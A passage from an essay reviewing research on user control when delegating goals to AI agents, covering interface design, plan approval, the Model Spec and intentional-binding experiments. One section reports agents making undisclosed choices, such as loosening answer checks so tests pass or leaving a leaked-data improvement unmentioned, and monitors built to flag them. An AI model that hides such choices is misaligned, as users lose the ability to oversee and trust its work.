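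The reply is weaker when the agent also does the checking. Nearly all the interviewees relied on tests that agents had written. If one agent writes the spec, the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in all three, and every test will still pass. There is also too much code to read. One interviewee said of a thousand-line change, "I'm not reading it". Ronacher imagines machines writing code and other machines reviewing it, "for humans to rubber stamp in the morning". He compares this to the textile industry, where responsibility for bad cloth moved from the weaver to the factory. He does not know how responsibility for software could move in the same way.

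The reply is even weaker outside programming. In a podcast transcript from Lenny's Newsletter, Willison concedes that code is easier to check than an essay or a lawsuit, because you can run it and see whether it works. People also usually approve code before it affects anyone, whereas a cab booking takes effect when the agent makes it, so the traveller can refuse only if the agent has to ask her first. And she can check only for what she thought to require. "The colleague knows the new pickup time" would be a good acceptance criterion, but if she had thought of it, she would probably have put it in the request.

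### Predictions

If this view is right, people who state only a goal should be about as ready to say they brought about a result that meets it as people who chose the steps. The view implies less about the immediate feeling of agency, which may depend on doing things oneself. People who state only a goal should be no more willing to ask for bad conduct that way than to order it explicitly, because they regard the standards as theirs to set. Observers should blame them about as much as if they had chosen the steps, and more if they skipped an easy check.

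If this view is right, we should also see users checking results against their own criteria and holding back what they can't verify. This prediction matters most because someone who approves everything unread controls little beyond the original request, even if she remains answerable for the outcome. One developer in the survey by Ververs and colleagues feared this, writing that reading an agent's work quickly gets boring, until "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works".

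## The view that interface design and the model's conduct decide

According to the third view, how much control users keep when they state a goal depends on the interface and how the model behaves. The first two views assume that stating a goal always has the same effect. Suppose two travellers type the same sentence about catching a flight. The first traveller's agent asks whether to tell her colleague, then shows her a plan with prices, and afterwards lists what it assumed. The second traveller's agent only sends a confirmation for a 6:15 cab. The first traveller can still decide most of what matters to her, while the second has to hope the agent guessed well.

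On this view, users keep control if the system asks when a request is unclear, shows its plan before acting, stays within what they meant and reports what it assumed. Interface designers decide some of this, and the companies that train the models decide the rest.

### Ask, act or do nothing

The idea is older than generative AI. In 1999, two years after Shneiderman and Maes debated delegation, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed combining their approaches in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment in her calendar, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

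If *p* is the probability that she wants the appointment, then:

expected value of acting = *p* × (value if she wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value if she doesn't)

The second value is usually negative, because she has to undo something. Doing the same calculation for asking and for doing nothing gives two thresholds for how sure the software is that she wants the action. Below the lower threshold it should do nothing, between the two it should ask, and above the upper one it should act. The more harm an unwanted action does, the surer the software has to be before it acts without asking. Horvitz also wanted software to do less when it was unsure, for instance by opening the calendar at the right week and letting her pick the time.

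LookOut only had to guess whether the user wanted one particular service. An agent given an open-ended request has to guess which of a huge number of possible results the user wants, and she may not have decided herself.

### When the user has no finished goal

Interface researchers mostly took the user's intention for granted, as Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*. Someone who clicks the bold button in a word processor has already decided to make a word bold, but a person asking a language model to "write a toast for Taylor" may not have decided how long it should be, whether it should be funny, or whether to mention that Taylor is retiring and plays golf.

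Subramonyam and colleagues call the distance between that first intention and a prompt that gets a good result the *gulf of envisioning*. A user may not know what the model can do, how to instruct it or what to expect. They added this gulf to those of execution and evaluation because someone who can type anything still has to work out what to type. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that closing the gulf will take both interfaces that make models easier to guide and models that understand users better.

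Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) turn the point into a criticism of how companies train models. Their title, *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his cleaning and falls asleep while it floods the room. People often come to an AI system with a vague goal they would normally refine by working on the task. They still phrase the request as an instruction, partly because an empty text box encourages this. A model trained to follow instructions then treats the prompt as a complete description of what they want and delivers a finished result, making decisions the user had not yet made.

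This can waste her time, because she has to revise work the system did too early. She may also be pleased at first but end up worse off, like a student who asks for a solved problem set and learns nothing from it. Or the first draft may anchor her, so that her later ideas are all variations on it.

Clarifying questions don't necessarily help. Jo and colleagues say most methods for training models to ask them assume the user knows the answer and just left it out. They tried two such systems on writing, education and advice. CollabLLM often produced polished work before the user had dealt with the main decisions, while STaR-GATE tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help. They would prefer a model that infers how far the user has got. It would ask someone starting an essay about her main idea, but write a draft for someone who already had a full outline. The interface would show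 the inferred stage and let the user go back.

They have not shown that such a system works, and their trial of the two existing ones was qualitative. But the argument challenges the view that users keep control of their goals, because people can't control goals they haven't formed.

It is less clear that the user wanted to make every decision the system makes early. The traveller has no opinion about cab companies, and an agent that made her form one would be a nuisance. The argument requires a way to tell which open choices matter to the user, and Jo and colleagues admit that this is hard to infer. For example, a student who ought to learn the method and an engineer who just needs the answer can type in the same maths problem.

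Early drafts may also help people form a goal, as they did for some of the programmers who worked from written specifications. Perhaps the same draft can make a user notice that she cares about something and keep her from thinking of alternatives. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task, and experiments could test this.

### Editing the AI's assumptions

*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) describes the Proactive Co-Creator (PaCC), a tool built to avoid anchoring. Suppose a user types "a cat hosting a party for its bunny friends". Before making a picture, PaCC shows its interpretation of the request, including details the user never mentioned, such as a patio. The user can correct these details and set how freely PaCC invents them to low, medium or high.

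Eight people from the researchers' own institution tried PaCC. Five worked in AI research or engineering, two were designers and one did user research. After a ten-minute demonstration, each spent half an hour making whatever stories, images or videos they liked, and then rated it and its features. A rating of 1 meant that a feature diminished their sense of agency, 3 meant no change and 5 meant an increase. They also compared each feature with the AI tools they normally used.

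| Feature | What users could do | Mean agency rating | More agency than usual tools | More control than usual tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | Pick from three to five answers, or click "You Decide" to leave it to the AI | 3.66 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Belief graph | See the objects in the scene and how they relate, with the AI's additions marked by dashed borders, and edit them | 3.75 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
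| Media attributes | Change the lighting, art style, camera angle or pacing | 3.29 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| Prompt refinement | Compare their own prompt with the AI's expanded version and edit it | 3.84 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 8 |
| PaCC as a whole | All of the above | 4.09 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 8 |

Everyone used all the features together, so the ratings don't show the effect of any single feature, and with only eight people, the differences between the means are too small to rank the features. Still, the clarifying questions were the only feature that everyone said gave them more agency than their usual tools. Of the six people who made that comparison for the belief graph, the most novel part of the design, two said it gave them less agency.

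One designer said the questions exposed things he had not thought through, but another participant, who picked from the options at every step, ended up unsure whether the result was what he had originally wanted. A list of answers can steer a user much as a first draft does. The designer also missed being able to make something visual and look at it, because with PaCC he had to imagine what his prompt would produce.

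Participants rated their ownership of the work (3.22 on average) and their authorship, meaning willingness to claim public credit (2.75), lower than their agency. These ratings also varied more from person to person than the agency ratings did.

Wang and Pushkarna call the study exploratory, and it has no comparison group. Participants compared PaCC with other tools from memory, after the researchers had told them the study was about their sense of agency. The study measured only what participants reported feeling, not whether the pictures came closer to what they had in mind.

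### Approving the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a controlled experiment that measured the results of 248 online participants on six simulated everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card or booking a flight. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan beforehand, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some had to accept what the agent did.

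| What participants could do | Average plan quality (1 to 5) | Tasks carried out correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.8 | 54% |
| Approve or correct each action | 3.8 | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% |

The differences in correct results were not significant overall, and the plans became slightly but significantly worse when people could edit them. Three of the six plans were perfect before any editing. In an alarm-setting task whose plan needed no changes, the share of correct results fell from 95% with no involvement to 75% with editing alone.

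Involvement did help when the agent made a mistake people could fix. In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody who couldn't edit the plan got a correct result, compared with 10–13% of those who could. In a trip-planning task, the plan was right, but the agent usually picked the wrong itinerary. Letting people check each action raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23% among those who couldn't edit the plan.

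He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan, and counted an answer as right if the participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. For the three flawed plans, no group was right more than 27% of the time. Being able to edit the plan made the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating, and did not improve participants' judgement.

These participants had real power over the agent, and 104 of the 121 who could edit plans changed at least one. But they often couldn't tell which changes a plan needed.

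GPT-3.5-turbo is far behind current models, which would make fewer of these mistakes. That could make editing even less useful, since people did the most damage to plans that were already right. But the experiment left out what this view considers the main reason for reviewing a plan, which is that it can remind people of preferences they forgot to mention. The traveller who reads "move cab to 6:15" might remember her colleague. Participants could compare the plan with their written task, but somebody else had set that task, so they had no forgotten preferences of their own to recall.

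### Choices that agents don't mention

A plan or report is only useful if it includes the choices the user would care about. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies choices that agents make during long software tasks without pointing them out to the user. Suppose a user wants to count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, but the agent writes code that also accepts answers with a similar meaning. The program runs and passes its existing tests, but its scores now mean something else. An agent that drops incomplete records from an analysis may also change which people the analysis covers.

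Either choice could be reasonable, and the user might have approved it, but she can't approve a choice she never hears about. This is also a problem for users who rely on acceptance tests to keep control of the result.

Sun and colleagues examined whether another AI model could read the record of the work and point out such choices. For one part of their benchmark, they took 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something and cut each record off just before the objection. Eight models read these shortened records and cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34–55% of sessions, depending on the model. When the researchers first organised the record into linked activities, the range rose to 37–61%. The three models they examined for the effect of length did worse on longer records, where users would most want help.

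Sun and colleagues also tried the method in five research tasks with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Without the extra review, Codex did not disclose the key issue in any of them. In one task, the plan included two measures of success without ranking them. With the review, Codex asked which had priority, and the user chose accuracy. In another, an apparent improvement came from validation data that had leaked into the training data. With the review, Codex told the user and kept the earlier version. The researchers adapted the cases from known problems, so the cases illustrate what can go unmentioned but don't measure how often it does.

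An agent could report every assumption it made, but the list might be nearly as long as the work itself. Someone or something has to choose what to include, and the monitors in this study were only moderately good at choosing.

### What OpenAI wants its models to do

Developers can also try to train models to better handle gaps in their instructions. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and revised it on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company said that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining "faithful to human intent and oversight".

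According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new Model Spec explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. It also calls for models to be truthful about what they do and what they are unsure of, and to strengthen people's ability to choose and act for themselves.

These aims can conflict. A model that infers the traveller's wishes from her old messages can do the task without interrupting her. But the more it infers, the fewer chances she has to say that this trip is different.

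The October 2025 version of the Spec addressed a similar problem with the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To prevent this, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This guidance is close to Horvitz's rule but doesn't use numbers.

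Much then depends on when asking is appropriate. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

The model is also supposed to obey parties other than the user. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. A user therefore directs the model within limits set by OpenAI and the app's developer, even if the interface doesn't show them.

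A developer's published aim for a model is weak evidence of how the model behaves. GPT-5.4, for example, seldom asked about the details that Wen and colleagues had removed from research questions. Not asking may not have broken OpenAI's rule, since answering the wrong question does less harm than an empty desktop. But users who expect the model to ask whenever something important is missing will often be disappointed.

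### Asking first or reporting afterwards

An agent that meets a gap in a request can ask before it acts, or it can make an assumption, act and report what it assumed. Jo and colleagues express the choice as a sum that a developer should minimise:

expected cost of a wrong guess + λ × cost of gathering more context

The second cost includes the user's impatience, and λ is the weight the developer gives it. The system mostly guesses when λ is high and mostly asks when it is low. Horvitz faced the same trade-off, though Jo and colleagues count harm that users may discover only later among the costs of a wrong guess.

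People delegate to save attention, but answering a system's questions uses it up. If the questions are frequent and dull, users may start clicking through them, and their answers then become poor evidence of what they want. A question can also suggest ideas the user didn't already have, as PaCC's options did for one participant. A system can only ask about gaps it has detected, so asking can't help in many of the cases that matter most.

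Acting first and reporting afterwards takes less time when the model guesses right. When it guesses wrong, the user has to read the report and notice the problem while she can still fix it. She can usually still fix an essay, although the draft may have narrowed her ideas by then. She may be able to cancel a cab before the deadline, but she can't take back a sent email. Jo and colleagues warn that when agents send messages or make purchases, a premature decision can cause irreversible harm.

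A sensible agent would make some decisions itself and ask the user about others. For example, it could choose the cab company and mention it afterwards, but ask before changing a booking that somebody else depends on. Permission rules can force an agent to stop before certain kinds of action, so some of these cases don't need the model's judgement.

If the developer sets λ, the developer decides how often users get a choice, even in a system designed to respect their agency. PaCC's three-level setting for how much the AI invents partly addresses this problem, because a user who can change the setting has some say in how much control she keeps, provided she knows what she is giving up.

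### Feeling in control without having control

The main objection to this view is that questions, plans and editable assumptions may make users feel in control without giving them more control. Developers have a commercial reason to offer only that feeling. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overcame their reluctance to use an imperfect algorithm once they could modify its results. A company that adds an edit button may therefore win customers whether or not the edits improve anything.

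In PaCC, what the interface shows could differ from what the image model does. The belief graph is a language model's interpretation of the prompt, and the image model never reads it, so "the AI's beliefs" is a generous name for it. When the user edits the graph, a language model writes her changes into a new prompt, and the image model makes the picture from that prompt. Her edit has an effect only if the new prompt includes it and the image model follows it. One participant, who liked the graph very much, wanted it to feed directly into the image model so that he could be more confident that the picture would reflect the relationships in it.

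Neither study settles the matter, because neither measured both results and the feeling of control. People reported more agency with the controls Wang and Pushkarna studied and got no reliable benefit from those He and colleagues studied, which makes the objection plausible. But the two systems and tasks were very different, and an experiment would have to measure both things in the same people to show that they felt more in control than they were.

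The objection also applies to responsibility. Once a user has approved a plan, the company that made the agent can say she knew what it would do. The participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* trusted most of the flawed plans they saw, so approval is poor evidence that someone understood what she approved. Approval is better evidence if the agent pointed out the doubtful choice in the plan and she had time to consider it. If the traveller's agent had written "your colleague will not know about the new time" and she had clicked "OK", she would find it hard to blame the agent.

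People who hold this view can accept the objection and use it to test designs. To pass, a control has to change what the system does, and the user has to be able to tell when to use it. Checking the itinerary passed in some cases, because participants could compare it with the written request, but editing a perfect plan for an alarm failed.

This view makes everything depend on the details, so it risks predicting nothing unless its supporters say which differences they expect. They should expect large differences between people who type the same goal into different systems, and small ones between people who state a goal and people who choose the steps, as long as both can see and change what matters. For instance, the colleague who typed "get my money back" might drop his false claim if the agent asked, "Were you ill?", because he would have to lie explicitly to keep it. Observers should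 blame a user more if the agent reported a risky assumption in time and she ignored it. The view is wrong if people who state only goals feel less agency, behave worse or check less whatever the system asks and reports, because something about stating goals would then have an effect of its own.

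## Whether people feel they caused what the system did

If asked, the traveller might well say that she had arranged the cab. It is harder to find out whether she felt that she was arranging it, because asking her makes her reflect and give a judgement. The ratings that Wang and Pushkarna collected from PaCC users, for example, were judgements of agency. To study the feeling of agency, psychologists mostly rely on an illusion about time.

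### Intentional binding

When people do something on purpose, they tend to perceive the time between the act and its effect as shorter than it was. The psychologist Patrick Haggard and two colleagues reported this in 2002, after an experiment in which pressing a button caused a tone. Haggard named the effect *intentional binding*. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made a participant's finger move, the time seemed longer. Many researchers have since treated binding as a sign of the feeling of agency.

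Suppose someone presses a key, hears a beep 400 milliseconds (ms) later and estimates the gap at 340 ms. Her error is 340 − 400 = −60 ms. People misjudge short gaps for many reasons, so this error alone doesn't show binding. She then listens to two beeps 400 ms apart, without pressing anything, and estimates that gap at 380 ms, an error of −20 ms. The 40 ms difference between the two errors is the binding, and researchers usually interpret a bigger difference as a stronger feeling of having caused the beep.

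Some researchers dispute that interpretation. The neuroscientist Anil Seth describes one experiment behind the dispute in NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019). Participants in virtual-reality headsets either pressed a virtual button, kept still while a virtual hand pressed it and a device tapped their finger, or watched the button press itself. A tone followed each time. Binding was as strong when the virtual hand moved by itself as when people really pressed, though a follow-up found that people felt more agency when they really pressed. Seth and his colleagues think that people perceive any two events that seem to share a cause as closer together in time, whether or not they intended either. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* had earlier found binding for mechanical causes too.

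Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, suspected a flaw in the usual comparison between people who move and people who only watch or listen. Their first experiment used that comparison. Participants underestimated the delay before a symbol changed colour by 149 ms when they pressed a key to change it, and by 79 ms when they only watched the symbol appear and change. In a second experiment, 40 people pressed a key in both conditions. In one, a white symbol turned yellow after the press. In the other, the symbols had been changing colour at random all along, so the change after the press seemed likely to have happened anyway. Participants rated their agency at 79% in the first condition and 26% in the second, but their underestimates of the delay, 131 ms and 143 ms, did not differ significantly.

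Equal binding doesn't show that people feel equally responsible for two results, and weaker binding may only show that they didn't move. These are serious problems for anyone who wants to use binding to find out whether AI users feel in control. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) avoided the second problem by having people steer a cursor alone, with a computer or with another person. Binding was about the same in all three cases, and they concluded that it mainly reflects how predictable the movement is.

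### Help from computers and orders to people

Earlier researchers trusted the measure more. Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, asked 24 people to move a mouse pointer to either of two targets, which set off a beep. Software pulled the pointer towards the nearest target with varying strength. The average error was −16.8 ms with no help and −16.3 ms with mild help, but +9.9 ms with medium help and +4.5 ms with strong help. Coyle and colleagues inferred that users keep the feeling of agency until the computer's help passes some point. The overall effect only just reached significance, so where that point lies is uncertain. Participants chose the target at every level of help, so if the inference is right, choosing the goal was not enough to preserve the feeling.

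Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, found a steadier decline. Thirteen people supervised a simulated aircraft and had to avoid other planes. At the lowest level of automation, they chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At higher levels, the computer took over first the choice, then the setting, and finally the button press. With each step, participants estimated a longer gap between engaging the heading and learning whether it had worked, and gave lower ratings for how much they had caused the manoeuvre.

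At three of the four levels, the participant pressed the same button just before the gap began, so the objection about moving and watching doesn't explain the differences between those three. Attention might explain them. Gutzeit and colleagues mention a theory that people notice less time passing when a task takes more of their attention, and someone who has just worked out a heading has had more to attend to. The decline was also absent at the shortest delay, 750 ms.

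Asking another person to act is more like instructing an agent. Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, put people in pairs. The leader pressed a key that caused a tone, and the follower pressed another key as soon as the tone sounded. In the second experiment, the follower's key press caused a second tone. Leaders judged the wait for the follower's key press to be shorter than followers did, which suggests leaders felt some agency over that key press. Leaders and followers gave similar estimates of the gap between the follower's key press and the second tone, and neither group showed any sign of binding.

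The leaders chose only when to press. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, gave participants more power. A "commander" told another participant whether to give a third a painful electric shock. Commanders estimated the gap between the key press and a tone at 477 ms on average, compared with 475 ms when they watched someone else choose and 437 ms when they chose and pressed the key themselves. Yet they rated their responsibility at 81.5% as commanders and 89% when acting freely, which was not a significant difference. Giving an order apparently felt like watching, even though people accepted responsibility for it afterwards. However, commanders did not move their hands, so movement may explain part of the difference in time estimates.

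### Instructing a computer with a key press

In a paper dated October 2026, Didion and colleagues reported two online studies that adapted the leader and follower experiment, with a computer as the follower. They ran the first while COVID-19 restrictions kept participants out of the lab.

In the first, a participant pressed a key, which caused a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved that way. In the *specific* condition, the participant pressed an arrow key and the computer used that direction. In the *general* condition, she pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Each participant completed 60 rounds in each condition and estimated one of three gaps in each round.

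The 35 people in the analysis underestimated the gap between key press and beep, showed no clear error for the gap between beep and voice, and overestimated the gap between voice and movement. Whether the command was specific made no difference. The researchers saw two weaknesses in this design. The beep came between the instruction and the computer's response, and participants had no reason to care where the square went.

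The second study removed the beep and turned the task into a game. A ghost-shaped character moved left or right and won or lost 10 points. In the specific condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key, and the voice repeated it before the character moved. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar, which again produced a random direction. Participants estimated the time either from key press to voice or from voice to movement. After every 18 rounds, they also rated from 0 to 4 how much they had caused the character's movement in the last round.

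| Study 2, 47 people analysed | Specific command (arrow key) | General command (space bar) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the direction | The participant | The computer, at random |
| Feeling of agency over the computer's voice | Binding | Binding, with no significant difference |
| Feeling of agency over the character's movement | No binding | No binding, with no significant difference |
| Judgement about the movement | Mostly "I caused it" | Mostly "I did not cause it" |

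Across both conditions, the mean error for the computer's voice was −41.9 ms, significantly below zero. The mean error for the movement was +30.6 ms, which was not significantly different from zero (p = .059). Didion and colleagues concluded that people felt they had caused the computer's immediate response but not the final outcome. Participants nevertheless judged that they had caused the outcome when they had chosen it, but in the general condition they mostly denied causing it, whether they won or lost points.

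The evidence about feelings is harder to interpret than the evidence about judgements. People tend to underestimate long gaps more than short ones, so the researchers subtracted the usual error for each length of gap from each error in estimated time and analysed the remainder. If the usual error for a 400 ms gap is −20 ms, an error of −60 ms counts as −40 ms. These remainders average roughly zero across a study, so if one of two gaps comes out below zero, the other has to come out above. The study shows that people compressed the first gap more than the second, but it can't show that the second had no binding. For that, some participants would have had to watch the same events without giving a command. Coyle and colleagues had warned in 2012 that estimating intervals is better for comparing conditions than for measuring binding in any one of them.

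The two gaps differ in how they began as well as in how directly the participant caused their endings. The first began with her own key press and the second with the computer's voice, so her physical movement could again account for some of the difference in the estimates. Participants also didn't estimate the whole time from the key press to the character's movement, which would have linked their own act to the outcome.

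Comparing specific with general commands avoids these problems, because participants pressed a key in both cases and estimated gaps of the same lengths. The lack of a difference may still mean either that choosing the direction doesn't affect the feeling of agency, or that binding follows cause and effect, since the space bar made the computer speak just as reliably as an arrow key did. If the second explanation is right, Gutzeit and colleagues would expect the same time estimates whatever participants felt.

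### From arrow keys to AI agents

Neither study used a language model, and the general condition is a poor stand-in for stating a goal. Someone who presses the space bar has no influence on whether the character goes left or right, so she is correct to say that she didn't cause it to go left. But the traveller who types "make sure I catch my flight on Tuesday" has told the agent what to aim for, and a different sentence would have led to a different result. So even if people disown random outcomes, they may not disown the results of broad goals.

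In one way, the arrow keys are closer to outcome-based interaction than the space bar is. Participants chose the result they wanted and the computer produced it. They then claimed the result as their own doing, although the computer had announced the direction and moved the character. But the computer had only one way to carry out the command, whereas an agent told to get someone onto a flight can reschedule the cab, book a train or wake the colleague at five in the morning. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people feel they caused the method an agent chooses.

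The study also had almost no rounds in which a specific command led to a bad result. Participants went for the points in 99% of the rounds with specific commands, and the researchers dropped the others from the analysis. So we don't know whether people would still say "I caused it" if the computer followed their specific command and something went wrong.

Other research suggests it is hard to predict whether users will feel they caused what an agent did. *Forced Yet Free* (2026) is about magicians who steer spectators' choices while leaving them feeling free. It argues that people's sense of having caused something draws on several cues, including whether they achieved their goal and whether a causal explanation seems plausible. When an agent succeeds, its users have both cues, even if the agent made every decision. When it fails, they lose at least one, so they may more readily feel they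 caused a good result than a bad one after giving the same instruction.

Computers also do not always weaken the feeling and leave the judgement intact. *Working with an online artificial partner* (Le and colleagues, 2026) found that participants who thought a virtual partner might also act in a shared task said they had less control than when they worked alone, but showed stronger binding. If binding measures the feeling, this reverses Didion and colleagues' finding, possibly because the virtual partner could take the participant's turn, while the computer in Didion and colleagues' study only carried out the participant's command.

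The experiments also used short delays, at most 700 ms in Didion and colleagues' studies and 2.25 seconds in Berberian and colleagues'. An agent may take ten minutes to arrange a trip, and we can't assume that an illusion about fractions of a second works the same way over that time. If the new findings did carry over, the traveller would feel that she had caused the agent's reply, "I'm on it", but not the booking that arrived later. That seems plausible, but the experiments didn't test it.

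### A split between feeling and judgement

On the view that control passes to the system, users who state only a goal should feel less agency and say so when asked. The experiments give some support to the first prediction, if binding measures what most researchers think it does. The evidence goes against the second when users have chosen the result, since they said they caused it even though the computer carried it out. Users who pressed the space bar did deny causing the result, but they had no control over it, so that finding would fit any of the three views.

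The split better fits the view that users keep control of their goals. Its supporters expected people to claim a result they had asked for, and made no firm prediction about the immediate feeling. But they also expected people who state a goal to claim the result as readily as people who carry out the steps. Didion and colleagues can't confirm this, because none of their participants moved the character directly. Caspar and colleagues made that comparison and found similar ratings, but their commanders gave exact orders to people.

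Kong (2026) raises a different problem for this view in *Reconceptualising the sense of agency*. Kong argues that researchers have concentrated on whether people feel control over external effects and, to a lesser extent, their own movements, but have neglected how people experience making a decision. Generative AI can influence people while they are still deciding. A user might rightly say that she caused a result by choosing it from an AI's list, even though the list did much to determine her choice.

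The drop between mild and medium help in the mouse experiment is the most relevant finding for people who think the interface determines whether users feel they caused an outcome, because the user's goal stayed the same and only the software changed. Didion and colleagues think users won't instinctively have this feeling, so they also suggest changing interfaces by adding "friction", such as a pause that makes people consider their responsibility before they give an instruction.

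They didn't test friction. It could make users readier to accept responsibility without giving them more control, just as an edit button that improves nothing could. Conversely, *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), an experiment with 450 people, reports that giving users more control over an agent doesn't necessarily make them feel they have more.

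### An experiment that would separate the views

A better test would give everyone the same task and the same result, and vary only how much of the work their instructions specify. Each participant could arrange a simulated trip by choosing each step, by giving a goal with limits, or by giving only the goal. The software would need several ways to pursue the goal, since otherwise the instructions would leave it no choice.

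To keep the results the same for both groups, the researchers could record the bookings made by people who chose each step and have the agent make identical bookings for people with the same goal. Some trips would go well and others badly. Everyone would finish by pressing the same "go" key, and the result would appear within a second, so that movement and waiting time didn't differ between groups. In another condition, participants would press the key and see a booking that was clearly unrelated to it, as in Gutzeit and colleagues' second experiment. If binding was just as strong in that condition, the researchers should stop using it to measure whether people feel they caused the result.

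After each trip, participants would also say whether they caused the result and, separately, whether they caused the way it came about. A single question would miss cases where the traveller believes she got herself onto her flight but does not believe she stranded her colleague. To test the third view, half the participants in each group would see the agent's plan and be able to change it before pressing the key.

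The experiment would need more people than most of the experiments described here. Gutzeit and colleagues cite a review that puts the typical size of binding in interval-estimation studies at about 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that size 80% of the time takes about 90 people if each takes part in both conditions. The effect of changing only the instruction could easily be smaller, and with 47 people, Didion and colleagues could have missed it.

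The first view would be right about judgements if people who gave only a goal disowned good and bad results alike. The second would be right if they claimed the results as readily as people who chose every step. If the third is right, showing people the plan would matter more than how they phrased the request. People could well claim the results they asked for but not the means, in which case a single rating of "agency" would be the wrong thing to measure.

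## Whether people regard the result as their own

Someone can say she caused a story to exist by asking for it and still not think of it as hers. For instance, the people who tried PaCC rated their ownership of what they made lower than their agency. But if setting the goal is what matters, people should regard whatever an AI makes for that goal as their own, or at least accept responsibility for it.

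### Ownership, authorship and responsibility

Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, imagines a language model that writes a division by zero into a student enrolment program. The developer who asked for the feature skims the change and approves it. The program crashes, and a student can't enrol. The model wrote the faulty expression, and approving it did not make the developer its author. Camargo points out that authorship doesn't determine who should have caught the fault or who has to get the student enrolled. Nor does it determine how the developer feels about the code, because people say "my code" about code they wrote, inherited or only have to repair.

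Researchers measure psychological ownership with questionnaires. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) asked people four questions about each story they produced, covering personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection, and averaged the answers. The answers were similar enough for averaging to make sense. But the average mixes ownership with responsibility, so it can't show whether one leads to the other. A 150-word story is also unlikely to hurt anybody, so "responsibility" for it probably means something closer to taking credit than to accepting blame.

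Authorship (whom people name as the writer) can differ from ownership (whether they feel the text is theirs). In a 2024 experiment by Fiona Draxler and colleagues, people either wrote postcards themselves or edited or chose ones that an AI had written, and then signed them. According to Joshi and Vogel, participants did not feel that the AI's text was theirs, but they didn't list the AI as an author. Draxler and colleagues called this the *AI ghostwriter effect*. They also found that people claimed authorship more readily when an AI had helped with a text than when a human had, as Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) note in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*. Perhaps people see the AI as a tool that needs no credit, or perhaps they don't expect it to object.

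A sense of ownership may also have several sources. Carrera and colleagues interviewed 18 writers who had tried writing with AI, and distinguished ownership that comes from the style, from the concept and from the effort. A user who states only a goal could keep the ownership that comes from the concept but lose the ownership that comes from style and effort.

### Longer prompts

Joshi and Vogel tested whether people feel more ownership of AI-written stories when they write longer prompts. In their first experiment, 31 people each wrote one story alone and prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, for three others. Every story had to be 150–200 words long and involve three given nouns, and the researchers set how long each prompt had to be. A second experiment, with 34 new people, tested longer prompts.

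| What the participant wrote | Ownership, first experiment (1 to 7) | Ownership, second experiment (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A 3-word prompt | 1.80 | – |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | – |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| A prompt of 175–200 words | – | 4.70 |
| A prompt of 200–250 words | – | 4.54 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 6.19 |

Ownership levelled off when the prompt was 75–100% as long as the story. Hardly anyone would write a 200-word prompt for a 150-word story, so the shorter prompts matter more in practice. Writing a 50–100-word prompt closed nearly half the gap in ownership between using a three-word prompt and writing the story alone. It took about four minutes on average, compared with nine and a half for writing a whole story.

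However, many participants went beyond stating a goal more precisely and started writing the story themselves in these prompts. Of the 62 prompts in the two longer conditions of the first experiment, 25 consisted entirely of plot and read like partly finished stories, while only four contained nothing but instructions.

At least three factors could explain why longer prompts increased ownership. The writer specifies more of the story, so more of the result is what she asked for. She also puts in more effort and has to think harder about what should happen. The correlations can't separate these factors, because all three rose with prompt length.

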